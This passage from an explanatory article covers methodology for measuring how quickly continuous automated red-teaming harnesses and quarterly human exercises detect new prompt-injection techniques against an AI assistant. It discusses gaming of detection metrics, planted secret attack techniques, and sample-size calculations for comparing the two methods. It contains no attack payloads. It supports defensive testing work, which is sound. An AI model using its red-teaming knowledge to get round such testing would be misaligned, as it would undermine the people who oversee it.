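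The start date can be just as uncertain. If the June exercise finds a weakness that the March exercise didn't report, the weakness may have appeared at any time in between, or the testers may have missed it in March. If a company assumed the midpoint, every such latency would be about 45 days, whatever the testers did, and the average would reflect only the interval between exercises. Testing older versions of the system, as described earlier, gives a better date.

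### When the average becomes a target

A team that has to reduce its mean time to detect can do so without detecting anything sooner, by splitting the classes it finds quickly into narrower ones. In the original example, splitting the technique found on day 3 into four classes lowers the mean from 18 days to 13. Counting easy variants as new techniques, as in the earlier example of the nightly harness, lowers it even more.

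A team can also shorten its mean time to detect by lowering its threshold for a flag. A monitor that flags every prompt detects each new technique on first use, so its mean time to detect is zero, but its false positive rate is 100%. Incident teams have a similar problem with the time to acknowledge an alert. The software vendor Rootly points out that engineers with a target for acknowledgement time will acknowledge alerts quickly without necessarily dealing with them.

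The most harmful incentive is to ignore old weaknesses. Finding the seventh technique on day 300 tripled the company's average detection time, so a team whose bonus depended on that average would have a reason to file the technique as a variant of another, or to stop running the harness on the unrepaired copy. Blameless warns that employees may hesitate to raise problems that would worsen a metric, and may misreport data when jobs or promotions depend on it. De Vesine and Luck, of the monitoring company Datadog, also say in a talk on incident metrics that naive measures of rare events create perverse incentives.

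Some of this is easy to prevent. The company can define what counts as a new class of attack before the year begins, and have someone outside the testing team apply the definition. It can measure the time until an analyst recognizes the attack, so that raising many flags doesn't shorten the result, and report the false positive rate. If there are ten new classes in a year, it can also publish all ten detection times, so that readers can see whether one slow case accounts for the average, along with the number of known techniques still undetected.

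### A 14-day figure without a source

Given these problems, a company might prefer to compare itself with an industry average. *The AI Red Teaming Playbook*, a guide for security teams from Nexus SecOps, lists the "average time to discover prompt injection in production" as 14 days. It gives the source as "Incident response data", without a link, a date or the name of the organisation that collected the data.

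The guide doesn't give the number of cases in the average or the point from which time was measured. The average could be the time testers took to find a weakness after release, or the time monitoring took to detect an attack. The other figures in the table have equally vague sources, such as "Industry surveys, 2025" and "Breach cost analysis".

Fourteen days is also Mandiant's median dwell time for 2025. The guide doesn't connect the two figures, so the match may be a coincidence, or somebody may have applied Mandiant's number to prompt injection. In that case, the figure would be a median relabelled as an average, and it would describe ordinary intrusions. No published dataset seems to support an average detection time for prompt injection, so a company shouldn't use fourteen days as a baseline.

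Better sourcing would solve only part of the problem. Companies also use different definitions and timing methods, so published averages "mostly measure bookkeeping", as Brown wrote of ordinary incidents in *What is MTTR?*.

### Separating the schedule from the method

A fair comparison between continuous and quarterly testing must first specify whether it is comparing testing frequency or testing method. A daily harness differs from a quarterly human exercise in both, because it runs more often and uses a program instead of people to search for attacks. If the harness finds attacks sooner, the result doesn't show which difference was responsible.

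A comparison with four groups could isolate the effect of the testing schedule. Two groups would use the same harness and the same total number of attacks, with one spreading them over every day of the quarter and the other running them all in one burst. The other two would use equally skilled human testers for the same total hours, with one working a little every week and the other working full time for two weeks. The difference within each pair is the effect of the schedule. Most companies would find four groups expensive. A company that only wants to choose between two available programmes can compare them directly, as long as it doesn't attribute the result to the schedule alone.

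The budgets should be equal and cover the whole process. For the exercise, that includes preparation and writing the report. For the harness, it includes computing, training its attacker and the hours analysts spend checking its findings. Otherwise a harness could appear cheap because another department pays for those hours.

### Testing with techniques that are new

The techniques also have to be new to both methods. One option is to freeze the harness and test it only with techniques published afterwards. The freeze has to cover the attack library, the judge and the language models inside the harness, because a model may have learned about a technique from its training data. A company that uses a supplier's model therefore needs a fixed version whose training data end before the techniques appeared.

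Human testers are harder to freeze because they read the news. If they can learn about a technique from a paper and the harness cannot, the comparison favours the people. Freezing a harness that searches for new papers automatically, as some now do, would also remove one of its main advantages. It would be fair to let both sides follow public research under rules they set in advance, but the result would then measure how fast they react to publications and reveal little about whether they can find unpublished techniques.

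Planted techniques can test that. A separate team invents attacks, or builds weaknesses into a copy of the system that holds no customer data, and keeps them secret. The team first checks that the existing defences don't stop each technique, which is the earlier test for a new class. The testers and the people who run the harness don't know how many techniques there are or when they begin. Some months should have no planted techniques, to show how often each side reports a discovery when there is nothing new to find.

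Planting solves two of the problems with real data, because the team knows every start date and has a complete list of the techniques. But the results depend on the planters' imagination. If they mostly combine known attacks, the harness will look better than it would against an unfamiliar mechanism. Several independent teams would produce a more varied set, and a comparison using both planted and newly published techniques would be more convincing than one using either alone.

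### What to measure

For both methods, the clock should start when the vulnerable version becomes available for testing and stop when an engineer has a report that identifies the mechanism. A panel can judge the reports without knowing which method produced them, so that one successful prompt buried among 500 duplicates doesn't count as a discovery. The start dates should be spread evenly over the quarter so that neither schedule gains from the timing.

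The simplest results to report are the shares of techniques each method finds within 30 and 90 days. In the original example, the harness found five of eight techniques (62.5%) within 30 days and six (75%) within 90. These shares include the techniques the harness has not found and need no assumption about when it will find them, as long as the company follows every technique for the full 90 days.

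Both the 30-day and 90-day periods are necessary. If start dates are evenly spread, about two thirds of techniques begin more than 30 days before the next quarterly exercise, so even perfect testers would not have found most of them by day 30. By day 90, nearly every technique has been through one exercise, so the result depends much more on how good the testing is. For the same reason, the comparison should show the full Kaplan–Meier curve for each method. The curves might cross, with the harness ahead early on and the human testers ahead later because they can find more kinds of technique.

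Eight techniques would be far too few for a firm conclusion. If a method finds six of the eight, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 35% to 97%.

### How many detections are enough

Medical researchers plan studies of this kind with Schoenfeld's formula, which gives the number of events a comparison needs. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival*, a study of cancer patients, works through it with the usual settings of a 5% significance level and 80% power. Power is the chance that the study will detect a difference that really exists. In terms of detection:

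D = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [g(1 − g) × (ln r)²]

D is the total number of detections in both groups, g is the share of techniques in one group, and r is how many times faster one method detects techniques than the other. If each technique has a constant chance of detection per day, halving the median latency means r = 2. With two equal groups:

D = 7.84 / (0.25 × 0.480) ≈ 65.3

The comparison therefore needs 66 detections, or 33 for each method. If ten new classes appear in a year and each is assigned to only one method, collecting those detections would take at least 6.6 years. By then, both the assistant and the harness would be very different from the ones the company started with.

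The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| The faster method's median, as a share of the slower one's | Detections needed | Years, one method per technique | Years, both methods on every technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 630 | 63 | 31.5 |
| Two thirds | 191 | 19 | 9.6 |
| Half | 66 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| One third | 26 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| One quarter | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

A large advantage would show up fairly soon, but no company could wait long enough to confirm a modest one. Medical trials detect small differences by recruiting thousands of patients. For example, in *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models*, a heart-failure trial designed to detect a ratio of about 0.85 requires 1,156 events.

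These are also minimum figures, because the formula gives the number of detections needed, not the number of techniques. If a quarter of the techniques remain undetected at the end, the company needs 88 techniques to get 66 detections. The cancer study fell short even though it enrolled 380 patients, well above the 247 it had calculated. It needed about 37 deaths, but only 27 patients died during the five years of follow-up.

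The formula also assumes that the ratio between the two methods' detection rates stays constant, but a quarterly exercise detects nothing for weeks and then several techniques at once. *An approach to trial design and analysis* describes a joint test for trials in which the ratio may change over time, and finds that the test generally needs about 20% more events, which would raise 66 detections to about 80.

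### Pairing and pooling

The simplest way to save time, shown in the last column of the table, is to test both methods on every technique. Each method runs on its own copy of the system, without access to the other's findings, so 33 techniques can produce 66 detections.

Pairing also removes some of the variation between easy and hard techniques, because both methods are tested on the same ones. With separate groups, one method may do better only because it happened to get the easier techniques. If the two methods' results have a correlation of 0.5, meaning that they tend to find the same techniques quickly and the same ones slowly, the required number falls by about another half, to about 17 techniques. At ten techniques a year, that takes less than two years.

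The gain would be smaller if the techniques that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for programs. If techniques that are hard for one are generally easy for the other, the correlation is negative and the company needs more than 33 techniques. A pilot with a few planted techniques would roughly indicate which case applies, but would be too small to estimate the correlation precisely.

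Companies could also combine their data. In jabenninghoff's example, one organisation would need about 80 years to collect enough incidents to detect a 10% improvement, but 80 organisations could collect them in one year. For AI systems, seven companies that each faced ten new classes of attack could reach 66 detections in about a year without pairing, if they detected nearly all of the classes. They would all have to use the same start event, stop event and rule for what counts as a new class, and a technique that appeared at all seven companies would not count as seven independent cases.
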